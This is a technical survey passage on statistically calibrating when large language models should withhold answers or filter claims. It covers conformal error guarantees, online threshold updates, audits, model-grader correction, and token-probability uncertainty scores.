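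*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents CIC, a method that directly controls the error rate among reported answers. For each candidate threshold, CIC counts how many labelled answers the system would report and how many of those are wrong. It then calculates an upper confidence bound, which the real error rate will exceed with only a small probability δ, such as 5%. CIC picks the threshold at which the system reports the most answers while the bound stays at or below the target α. *COIN* (2025) had already chosen thresholds in much the same way.

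Dong and Shinnou use two bounds. The Hoeffding bound adds a margin to the observed error rate, so that with k errors in m reported answers it equals

$$\frac{k}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which a sample of m answers would contain k or fewer errors with probability exactly δ. It is usually much tighter than the Hoeffding bound when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 reported answers with Clopper–Pearson and 600 with Hoeffding.

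Testing many thresholds on the same labels increases the chance that one passes by luck. Each bound fails 5% of the time, so a designer who scans a thousand thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes will tend to pick one of the failures. CIC's theorem deals with this by fixing K thresholds before anyone looks at the labels and allowing each a failure probability of only δ/K. With 100 candidate thresholds, this correction raises the minimum number of error-free answers needed for certification from 59 to 149.

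Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm omits this correction. It tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and uses the full δ each time. They justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order without dividing δ. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, and the printed algorithm continues and accepts any later threshold that passes, so the theorem doesn't cover it. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans thresholds the same way with the same Clopper–Pearson bound, and for that reason claims no finite-sample guarantee.

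Error rates still mostly stay within the targets. Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy as the score and 100 random splits into calibration and test questions. With a 10% target on TriviaQA, the Clopper–Pearson version had average error rates between 8.6% and 9.2%, and the models answered between 52% and nearly 100% of the questions. With a 5% target, the Hoeffding version found no acceptable threshold in any split for six of the seven models.

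One of the exceptions may reflect luck in the calibration splits. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the Clopper–Pearson version found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. A scan is more likely to succeed on splits whose calibration answers happened to look good. The labels on TriviaQA are approximate, because an answer counted as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. The bound applies to correctness as defined by that measure and doesn't account for answers the measure mislabels.

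### An average constraint instead of a confidence bound

Confidence bounds are conservative, so thresholds based on them allow fewer answers to be reported. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, build on an earlier method called LEC, which expresses the error limit α as a condition on a sum. Each reported error adds 1 − α, each reported correct answer subtracts α, and a withheld answer adds nothing. The error rate among reported answers is at most α exactly when the expected total is zero or less. With α = 0.15, an error adds 0.85 and a correct answer subtracts 0.15, so it takes nearly six correct answers to offset one error.

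A stricter threshold lowers this sum when it removes an error and raises it when it removes a correct answer. This rules out a standard theorem that would give a guarantee for a finite calibration set, because the theorem requires that a stricter threshold never raise the sum. Lin and Dong instead require the sum, with a small safety correction, to stay below zero at the chosen threshold and at all stricter ones. They prove only that the error rate settles at or below the target as the calibration set grows without limit, and they warn against presenting this as a guarantee for any particular calibration set.

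They compared several rules on two models and two question sets, with a target of 15% and 100 random splits. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions:

| How the threshold is chosen | Error rate among reported answers | Answer rate | Splits over the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting errors, no correction | 17.0% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 11.9% | 47.8% | 2% |
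| LEC | 14.6% | 58.7% | 20% |
| Lin and Dong's method | 13.9% | 55.3% | 9% |

Thresholds chosen by simply counting errors on the calibration set exceeded the target error rate in most splits, for all four combinations of model and question set. This happens because searching for the most permissive threshold that appears to meet the target favours thresholds that meet it on the calibration set only by chance. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound almost always kept errors within the target but reduced the share of questions answered by 14 percentage points. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, Lin and Dong's method exceeded the target in 26% of splits when calibrated on 100 labelled answers and in 12% when calibrated on 1,500.

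The figures for their own method need some caution, because the rule as printed is very unlikely to have produced them. The rule has to hold at the strictest threshold, where the system may report only one answer. One correct answer subtracts 0.15/n from the average, while the correction adds 0.85/(n + 1), so the rule fails and the system withholds everything unless many answers tie for the best score. Such ties are unlikely in the MedMCQA results, which use the entropy of the option probabilities as the score. The experiments presumably skipped the strictest thresholds.

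An error target also differs from the cost rule, even when the numbers seem to match. Suppose a correct claim gains the user 1 point and an error loses 9. The cost rule then reports only claims that are at least 90% likely to be correct, while a 10% error target requires the reported claims to be 90% correct on average. If 100 claims each have a 95% chance of being correct and another 100 each have an 85% chance, a method that reports as much as the target allows will report all 200. The first hundred gain an expected 50 points and the second hundred lose 50, so the user gains nothing on average. The cost rule reports only the first hundred, for an expected gain of 50 points.

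### What an average can hide

A guarantee that holds on average can fail badly for some questions. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, and 98% of the filtered answers to them are free of false claims, compared with 58% for the hard questions. The overall rate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, so the system meets its 90% guarantee. But a user who asks only hard questions gets an answer with a false claim 42% of the time. Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose 95% ranges are never right for patients under 25, which is possible as long as the ranges for older patients are right more than 95% of the time.

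No useful method can provide a guarantee for each individual question without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem from Vovk (2012) and from Lei and Wasserman (2014). If a method's ranges contain the outcome with probability 1 − α for almost every individual case, whatever the distribution of the data, then the ranges have infinite expected length for almost every case, apart from cases that recur with positive probability. An infinitely long range excludes nothing, and its counterpart in text is an empty answer. The theorem holds because an exact case seldom appears twice, so even very good results on similar cases can't rule out failure on this one.

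A weaker goal is a guarantee that holds for every group making up at least a chosen share of all cases. The ordinary method can achieve this if the designer sets a much stricter target. A group with at least a tenth of the cases can have at most ten times the average error rate, so a 99.5% guarantee on average ensures 95% in every such group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this if the groups can be anything. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists later attempts, which either relax the goal further or add assumptions about the scores.

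Designers can provide guarantees for groups they name in advance, such as medicine or geography, most simply by calibrating a separate threshold for each group. Each group then needs its own labelled answers. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 per group, or 792 for eight groups. The system also has to recognise which group a new question belongs to.

### Lowering the guarantee to keep more of the answer

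Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, give a guarantee for several named groups at once, even if the groups overlap. They fit a function that predicts the threshold from features of the question and answer, rather than using one threshold throughout. They use quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile rather than an average. The fit includes the new answer, with a trial value, alongside the labelled ones, so it treats the new answer the same way as the others, as in the rank argument. If the features mark membership of each group, the guarantee holds within every group.

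They tested this on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by how often readers viewed their Wikipedia pages. A biography counted as acceptable with up to three false claims, because a stricter standard would have left nothing useful to guarantee for some subjects. With one threshold for everyone, the failure rate varied with the subject's popularity. With the new method, the rate was close to the target in every group, because the system kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

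For obscure or difficult questions, this can remove almost every claim. Cherian and colleagues therefore also let the guarantee level vary. The designer chooses what share of each answer's claims to keep, which was 70% in their medical experiment. A second regression, fitted on separate data, estimates the highest level that allows this for each question, and the system shows that level with the answer. For a question about how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90% guarantee deleted nearly the whole answer, and lowering it to 63% kept almost all of it. In tests on medical questions, the levels ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. Among answers issued with a level between 70% and 80%, for example, about 70% to 80% had no unsupported claims.

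Better scores reduce the need for this compromise. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible, and the share kept under a 90% guarantee rose from 24% to 39%. GPT-3.5-Turbo also produced the labels by checking each claim against a reference answer. Language models wrote some of those references, so the guarantee is partly about agreement between models.

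The varying level falls furthest on questions where the model is least reliable, whether or not an error there would be dangerous. If an answer has a 63% chance of being free of errors, showing it is justified only if a flawed answer does less than 1.7 times as much harm as a sound one does good. That level may be acceptable for a film synopsis, but it is hard to defend for vaccination advice. The varying level at least shows the reader the lower figure, which a fixed threshold with an uneven failure rate would not.

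### Dividing scores by a predicted quantile

Cherian and colleagues' method needs someone to choose the groups or features. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) try to learn the differences between questions from the questions' wording. Their scores measure uncertainty, so the system keeps claims that score below a cut-off. The safe cut-off for a labelled answer is the lowest score of any false claim in it.

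The method represents each question's meaning as a list of 32 numbers. It uses one part of the labelled data to train a small neural network that takes these numbers and predicts a quantile of the safe cut-off for similar questions. On a second part, it divides each answer's safe cut-off by the network's prediction and calibrates a single threshold for these ratios. For a new question, it divides each claim's score by the prediction and keeps the claim if the result does not exceed the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and the network predicts 0.2 for a question about a landmark and 0.4 for one about an invention, the method keeps claims that score up to 0.18 in the first answer and up to 0.36 in the second.

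The average guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly. Rubashevskii and colleagues train the network on separate data, so it applies the same fixed calculation to the calibration answers and the new answer, and the rank argument applies to the ratios. The quality of the network's predictions only affects how evenly errors spread across questions.

The experiment used eight categories of question. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3 12B each produced 300 long answers per category, and GPT-4o labelled the claims in them. Rubashevskii and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 random splits. They calibrated on all eight categories together and did not give the adaptive method the category of each question. The table gives the percentage of filtered answers with no false claim, for which the target was 80%.

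| Category | Mistral, one threshold | Mistral, adaptive | Gemma, one threshold | Gemma, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6 | 81.0 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| Biographies | 81.4 | 79.5 | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| Artworks | 75.5 | 81.1 | 65.1 | 81.2 |
| Books | 84.3 | 80.9 | 86.1 | 81.0 |
| Cities | 79.3 | 79.9 | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Movies | 83.6 | 79.1 | 87.7 | 80.0 |
| Landmarks | 73.3 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
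| Events | 78.0 | 81.5 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| Average distance from 80 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 0.9 |

With a single threshold, more than a third of Gemma's filtered answers about artworks contained a false claim, compared with an eighth of those about movies. The adaptive method removed most of this unevenness. It came closer to the target than the method of Cherian and colleagues, which was given the categories but missed by 1.6 points for Mistral and 2.1 for Gemma, mostly because it was too strict. Calibrating each category separately came closest, with gaps of 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.5 for Gemma. The improvement also held at a stricter target of 95%, where the average gap for Mistral fell from 1.9 points to 0.6.

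These results are averages over 100 splits, but a company calibrates only once. Within a category, the standard deviation across splits was about 5 to 6 points for the adaptive method and 3 to 5 for the single threshold. Much of that variation comes from testing on only about 90 answers per category, but the network's predictions add some too. The categories also differed clearly in wording. A method that relies on wording would have more difficulty with questions that look alike but differ in difficulty.

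The larger problem is that the scores barely separate true claims from false ones. Rubashevskii and colleagues measured how well six scoring methods pick out false claims, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect method gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of claims that are false. The best method reached 0.36 for Mistral, 0.37 for Llama and 0.24 for Gemma, against 0.19, 0.17 and 0.14 for random scores. With rankings this weak, a strict guarantee requires deleting most claims. The adaptive method kept an average of 3.7 claims per answer for Mistral and 4.8 for Gemma, and it deleted 82% and 81% of the correct claims. The single threshold did about as badly. Adapting to the question spread the errors more fairly, but it could not make up for the weak scores.

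### Making a claim less specific

Deleting a doubtful claim also discards any part of it that was right. A model that can't reliably give the exact year of an event may still get the decade right. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) rewrites a doubtful claim as a vaguer one. Another option is to hedge with a word such as "probably" or a figure such as 80%, but readers interpret the words differently, and the figure could mean either the model's confidence or the chance that the claim is right.

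The method samples many answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning. The largest group supplies the original claim. At each step, a language model then adds other groups, starting with those closest in meaning, and writes a claim that covers everything collected so far. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020 and the other answers are 2019 and 2016, the model adds 2019 first, even if 2016 was more frequent, because a claim about 2019 to 2020 is easier to express than one about two separate years. The claims grow vaguer as they cover a larger share of the sampled answers.

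The setting to calibrate is the share of sampled answers that the claim must cover. In theory a vaguer claim is true whenever the specific one is, but a language model writes the claims, and its vaguer claims may not follow from its specific ones. The error rate might therefore rise at some settings as the claims become vaguer. Jiang and colleagues use a procedure called Learn-Then-Test, which works even if the error rate doesn't fall steadily. For each setting, it uses the labelled data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and it accepts the setting only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

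Under the cost rule, a vaguer answer can be worth more than no answer. In an invented example, the exact year is worth 1 to the user if right and has a 60% chance of being right, while the decade is worth 0.5 if right and has a 95% chance. A wrong answer is worth −4 in either case. Reporting the year is then worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 on average, withholding it is worth 0, and reporting the decade is worth 0.475 − 0.2, or about 0.28. A user who needs the exact year, say to fill in a form, gets nothing from the decade and would be better off with a system that withholds the claim or looks up the year.

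A vague enough claim is always true, as is an empty answer. Jiang and colleagues chose a measure of accuracy that doesn't penalise generality, and by that measure a model with 7 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions. The measure gives the small model full credit for vaguer answers, so the result doesn't show that it would be more accurate than GPT-4o if their answers were equally specific.

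## Updating a threshold from errors seen in use

A threshold chosen on a calibration set can go out of date, but an operator who finds out which answers were wrong can use those errors to correct it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by adjusting a single number. A conformal method turns an error level α into a threshold. Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed α in that calculation with a working level $\alpha_t$, which moves after every case t:

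$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

The target α stays fixed, γ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if case t was an error and 0 otherwise. In claim filtering, a case is an error if the filtered answer contains a false claim, so an empty answer is never an error.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error lowers the working level by 0.045, which makes the threshold stricter. A success raises the level by 0.005, which loosens the threshold. One error cancels nine successes, so the level stays steady at an error rate of 10%. The made-up run below uses a calibration set of 99 labelled answers, for which a level of 0.1 selects the 90th smallest safe threshold.

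| Case | Working level | Threshold used | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th | success | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 90th | success | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 89th | error | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 94th | success | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 93rd | error | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 98th | error | −0.020 |
| 7 | −0.020 | withhold everything | success | −0.015 |

The system withholds everything for six cases, and each counts as a success. This raises the level to 0.010, and the system starts reporting again with the highest of the 99 thresholds.

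Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of share-price volatility, with a 10% target and γ = 0.005. Over two-year windows, the error rate stayed within the range that chance alone would produce around 10%. With a fixed level, it strayed much further, for example on Fannie Mae's shares during the 2008 financial crisis. They plot four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive rule did well on all 12. A larger γ reacts faster to a change but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

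### A limit on the number of errors

If E is the number of errors in the first T cases, adding up the updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\,(\alpha T - E).$$

The working level can't fall below −γ. Whenever it is below zero, the system withholds everything and makes no error, so the next step is upward. A single step down from zero or above is smaller than γ. Substituting $\alpha_{T+1} \ge -\gamma$ and rearranging gives an upper bound on the average error:

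$$\frac{E}{T} \le \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

In the example, (0.1 + 0.05)/0.05 = 3, so the system never makes more than three errors beyond 10% of the cases, or at most 13 in the first 100 and 103 in the first 1,000. Reducing γ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the allowance from three errors to 21. The proof uses only the arithmetic of the updates and does not assume exchangeability, so the bound holds even if the questions change overnight or a hostile user chooses them.

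Gibbs and Candès also prove that the average error can't stay far below the target. When the level exceeds 1, their method outputs an empty range, which always misses the outcome, and the miss lowers the level. Claim filtering has no such correction, because the loosest setting reports every claim and every claim may be true. If a model makes errors in only 4% of its unfiltered answers, the error rate stays at 4% and the level rises indefinitely, by an average of 0.003 per case.

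This does no harm until conditions get worse. After 1,000 such cases, the level is about 3.1, and it would take 47 errors in a row to bring it below 1, where the filter can start removing claims again. Capping the level at 1 solves the problem, and the upper bound still holds because a cap can only make the level lower than the sum of the updates. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) likewise adds explicit boundary actions to the rule, for a task where a system picks a cheap set of options, at least one of which must succeed.

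The upper bound depends on being able to withhold everything. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, Tu and Giesecke (2026) replace the always-correct but useless output with a more informative fallback that can be wrong. They note that the level then has no automatic lower limit. A product that must always give an answer has the same problem.

### Bursts of errors and empty answers

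Errors can arrive in bursts even when the average is on target. If the level is capped at 1, any stretch of cases starts from a level of at most 1, so the same derivation applies to it. With γ = 0.05, a stretch of 100 cases can contain up to 10 + 1.05/0.05 = 31 errors. With γ = 0.005, the limit is above 100, so it doesn't restrict the number of errors at all. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, note that a bad period after a sudden change hardly affects the overall average if it is surrounded by long stable periods. They therefore also measure the worst window of 100 or 250 consecutive cases, which an operator with enough labels could do too.

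Like conformal factuality, the rule counts withheld answers as successes. If a model is always wrong, the system in the long run withholds nine of every ten answers. The measured error rate is then 10%, which meets the target, even though every answer users see is wrong.

### Learning from users' ratings

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, control the error rate among reported answers instead, using only a thumbs up or down on each one. Their method assigns a weight to each of 1,000 candidate thresholds and uses the weights to draw one at random for each question. If the system reports an answer with a score of 0.8, the user's rating applies to every threshold up to 0.8, since they would all have reported the same answer. If it withholds an answer with a score of 0.4, the user gives no rating, and the operator learns only that every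 threshold above 0.4 would have withheld it too. Thresholds lose weight faster for leading to errors than for withholding too much.

The excess over the target error rate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, even if users choose questions in response to the system's past behaviour. But the guarantee is loose at realistic lengths. With 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the bound allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 7.5 percentage points if the system answers everything and by about 14 if it answers half. The method did better than this bound in a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% target. GPT-5.4's error rate among reported answers fell to about 11%, compared with about 19% when it answered everything.

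Error rates were much higher than average for some groups of questions. Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, in streams of 60,000 with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was about 5–7% on TriviaQA and 16–21% on Natural Questions, whatever the mixture. When Natural Questions made up 20% of a steady stream, GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 7.0%, which met the target even though the rate on the harder questions was at least 16%. When they made up 80%, the overall rate was 13.8%. An operator can keep a separate working level for each group, but each group then has its own allowance for extra errors. With adaptive conformal inference and γ = 0.05, eight groups could have 24 extra errors in total, compared with three for a single shared level.

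These tests supplied a rating for every reported answer. Real users rate few answers, and they don't choose which ones at random.

### Late labels

A correction may arrive long after the answer, for example when a customer discovers a billing mistake at the end of the month. El Halabi and Brandt analyse a version of adaptive conformal inference in which every label arrives τ cases late. The updates then form τ separate sequences. With a delay of five, the outcome of case 1 sets the level for case 6, and the outcome of case 6 sets the level for case 11. Cases 2, 7 and 12 belong to another sequence.

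Each sequence allows three extra errors at γ = 0.05, so together they allow 3τ. With a delay of 50 cases, that is 150 extra errors, so the bound is 25% after 1,000 cases and 11.5% after 10,000.

How much a delay matters also depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt simulated forecasting errors and compared the delay with how long past errors remain informative. This ratio explained performance well when each error resembled the one before it, but less well for other patterns. For a language model, a month's delay may be tolerable when the subject matter changes slowly, but after a sudden change in the news, the updates would be based on questions users no longer ask.

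### Answers that nobody checks

Some answers are never labeled right or wrong, and Tu and Giesecke prove that the error rate among them can't be determined from the observed data without further assumptions. Suppose users rate 100 of 1,000 answers and mark five as wrong. The operator's records would look the same whether the other 900 contained 45 errors or 900. Tu and Giesecke's guarantee therefore assumes that labels go missing completely at random, meaning that whether a label appears doesn't depend on the case. User ratings are unlikely to satisfy this assumption, because people complain about errors they notice and a convincing false claim is easy to miss.

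Other recent work makes different assumptions about what the operator sees. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a system that outputs several candidate answers, where the operator learns the correct one only if it is among them. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody checks the answers the system gives. For each case, the system either produces a set of possible labels or asks a person for the correct label, but never both. It asks at random on a share $T^{-1/3}$ of the T cases, which is 1% when T is one million. Each label from a person shows how every candidate threshold would have performed on that case.

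On average, the system's sets contain the correct label in at least a chosen share β of all cases, minus a shortfall of

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\ln M}+1}{T^{1/3}},$$

where M is the number of candidate thresholds. With 32 thresholds, the shortfall is about 5 percentage points for a million cases. It is 23 points for the 8,584 ordinary prompts in one of their tests, in which a small classifier sorted requests to language models into safe ones and 13 kinds of risk. The system asked for about 5% of the labels in that test. Adaptive conformal inference had every label and produced smaller sets for the same success rate, but Skalse and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small. Their guarantee assumes a sequence fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who change their requests after seeing how the system behaves.

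### Random audits

An operator can avoid relying on users' ratings by choosing which answers to check. If a random draw decides, with a known probability for each case, then missing labels are random by design. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, divide each update by the probability p of seeing the label. Applied to the working level, this gives

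$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)\,\frac{\text{obs}_t}{p_t},$$

where $\text{obs}_t$ is 1 if someone checks the case and 0 otherwise. An audit of one answer in 20 multiplies each update by 20, so the average movement is the same as if someone had checked every answer. The probability can vary. An operator might check half of the answers about drug doses and one in 50 about films, as long as every answer has some chance of being checked.

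Sparse audits weaken the bound. If every answer has the same probability p of being audited, the earlier derivation shows that the expected number of errors exceeds αT by at most $\alpha_1/\gamma + 1/p$. With p = 0.05, the operator has to lower γ to 0.0025 to keep the steps at 0.045 and 0.005. The maximum excess is then 40 + 20 = 60 errors, compared with three when someone checks every answer. Over 10,000 answers, this still limits the expected error rate to 10.6%, but that is an average over the random audit draws, and an unlucky series can produce a higher rate.

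Audits should also include withheld claims, because otherwise the operator can't see how many correct claims the threshold removes. The update rule doesn't need them, since a withheld claim can't count as an error.

Audits also measure the error rate directly, and the Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit for it. With no errors in 300 independent random checks, the 95% limit is the rate e at which $(1-e)^{300}$ equals 5%, which is 0.99%. When n checks find no errors, the limit is roughly 3/n. One error in 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%. Fifteen errors in 300 give an estimate of 5%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to one point takes about 1,800 checks.

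Several conditions apply to these figures:

- The limit covers only the population the sample came from, so a 1% limit for each of eight topics takes 2,400 clean checks.
- Claims from the same answer often fail together, so 300 claims from 60 answers carry less information than 300 from separate answers.
- An operator who calculates a 95% limit every week should expect it to be too low in two or three weeks of the year if the true rate is right at the edge.

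### When the grader makes mistakes

The person or model that checks an answer may also be wrong. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies what happens when the update rule receives some outcomes reversed. The paper's bound gets worse as the difference between the numbers of false alarms and missed errors grows. When successes are much more common than errors, a grader that misjudges both at the same rate will find that most of its mistakes are false alarms. The threshold then becomes too strict, as it did in the paper's image classification tests.

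Suppose the target error rate is 10%, the system answers nearly everything, and the grader mislabels 5% of correct answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as correct. The measured error rate settles at 10%, but the true rate is only about 5.6%, so the system is withholding more than it needs to. Missed errors alone push the true rate above the target. If users notice only half of the errors and never complain about a correct answer, a measured 10% means a true rate of 20%. One of Wang and colleagues' remedies is to ignore feedback that must be false. In claim filtering, this would mean ignoring any reported error in an empty answer.

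Suppose the same grader is used to audit 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. On average, it flags 47.5 of the wrong claims and 47.5 of the 950 correct ones. The measured error rate is then 9.5%, almost twice the true rate of 5%, and half of the flags are false alarms.

If the grader's failure rates are known, the operator can undo the distortion. Let $\hat p$ be the share of claims the grader flags, $q_1$ the share of wrong claims it flags and $q_0$ the share of correct claims it passes. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for model graders, estimates the true error rate as

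$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.095 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.05.$$

An operator has to estimate the two failure rates from claims that people have also labelled, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. The corrected error rate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. With 200 claims labelled as correct, an operator can measure a 5% false-alarm rate only to within about 3 percentage points, and this alone makes the corrected error rate uncertain by about 3 points.

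The grader's failure rates also have to stay the same. If its false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 3% because the answers have changed, the measured error rate becomes 7.6%, and the old correction gives 2.9% although the true rate is still 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a weak grader amplifies such mismatches, because the formula divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. The divisor is 0.9 for a grader that is right 95% of the time in both directions, but only 0.4 for one that is right 70% of the time. Using the same correction for two models can also favour one of them if the grader's failure rates differ between them.

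Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.4-nano to grade answers in their main question-answering tests. They compared its ratings with human labels on about 4,300 answers to Natural Questions, and the two agreed on 91.7%. The grader was given the reference answer, which a grader of live traffic usually doesn't have. Even so, the 8.3% disagreement rate was higher than the 5% error target in one of the paper's experiments. Correcting a measured error rate for the grader's mistakes also requires knowing how often it marks correct answers wrong and how often it marks wrong answers correct, which a single agreement figure doesn't show. If both rates were 8.3%, a true error rate of 5% would be measured as 12.5%. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes in the human labels, though, and the high error rates on Natural Questions may partly reflect correct answers that the grader marked wrong.

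### Correcting a model grader with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a large sample that only the model has graded with a small random sample that both the model and people have graded. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes out the estimator. For N claims graded only by the model and n claims graded by both,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(z_j - \lambda g_j),$$

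where g is the model's verdict, z is the human one, and 1 means wrong. The first term is the model grader's result and the second corrects it. The number λ sets how much weight the model grader gets, and at λ = 0 only the human labels count.

Suppose the model grader flags 9.5% of 10,000 claims. In another 400 claims, drawn at random from the same traffic, it flags 10% and people find 5.5% wrong. With λ = 0.5, the estimated error rate is 0.5 × 9.5% + (5.5% − 0.5 × 10%) = 5.25%. This is lower than the 5.5% from the human labels alone because the grader flagged a larger share of the small sample than of the large one, which suggests that the small sample contained more errors than usual.

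The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, even if the grader is biased, as long as the human labels are correct and the small sample is random. The operator doesn't need to know the grader's failure rates or assume they match last month's. Skipping the human correction is risky. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, intervals based on uncorrected model predictions missed the true value.

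The amount of human labour this saves depends on the grader. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the human verdicts that the model's verdicts explain. For a grader that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, R² is about 0.45 when 5% of claims are wrong, so the method saves nearly half of the labels. With 400 human labels, the margin of error falls from about 2.1 percentage points to 1.6. These gains require a λ near 0.5. With λ = 1, the same grader saves nothing, because its mistakes add as much noise as its correct verdicts remove.

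The saving in human labels also shrinks as the system improves. When only 1% of claims are wrong, most of the grader's flags are false alarms, and R² falls to about 0.14. An operator with a strict threshold and a low error rate therefore needs about 86% as many human labels as they would without a model grader.

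## Benchmark comparisons of methods that read a model's outputs

A calibrated threshold can hold errors to a target with any score, but if the score ranks claims badly, the system has to withhold most of the correct ones. The quality of the ranking depends on the method that produces the score. The most widely used methods read only a model's outputs, meaning its text and, where the provider allows it, its token probabilities. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025), Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues ran nearly 30 methods, most of them of this kind, through the same software. The methods differ a good deal in the information and computation they need.

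| Method | Needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, token entropy | token probabilities | almost none |
| Claim-conditioned probability | token probabilities and an entailment model | small |
| Verbal confidence | text | a few words, or a second question |
| P(True) | the probability of one word | a second question |
| Repeated sampling | text, and for some versions token probabilities | usually five to ten more answers |
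| Ensembles and Bayesian methods | the model's weights | several models, or more training |
| Checking against retrieved text | documents and an entailment model | a search and a comparison per claim |

### Token probabilities

The cheapest score is the probability of the answer itself, either as it stands or normalised for its length of T tokens. Many papers report the inverse of the normalised figure, called perplexity. Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, not only the probability of the token that the model wrote:

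$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

It is low when the model puts nearly all of its probability on one token and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

These scores reflect all of a model's uncertainty about the next word, including uncertainty about which detail to mention first. Suppose a model has written "The bridge opened in" and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "1937", 0.3 to "May", 0.1 to "1933" and 0.1 to other continuations that don't contradict 1937. The probability of "1937" is only 0.5, mainly because the date could also start with the month.

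Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to keep only the doubt about the fact. It uses an entailment model, a small network trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The method swaps each token of the claim for the model's other likely choices, and the entailment model compares each altered claim with the original. For token j, with alternatives $y_j^k$,

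$$\text{CCP}(y_j) = \frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{implies}} P(y_j^k)}{\sum_{k:\ \text{implies or contradicts}} P(y_j^k)}.$$

In the example, "May" and the harmless continuations neither imply nor contradict the claim, so the calculation leaves them out, and the result is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. The claim's score is the product of these values over its tokens. The method needs no further answers from the model and can score a single claim inside a long answer.

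### Asking the model

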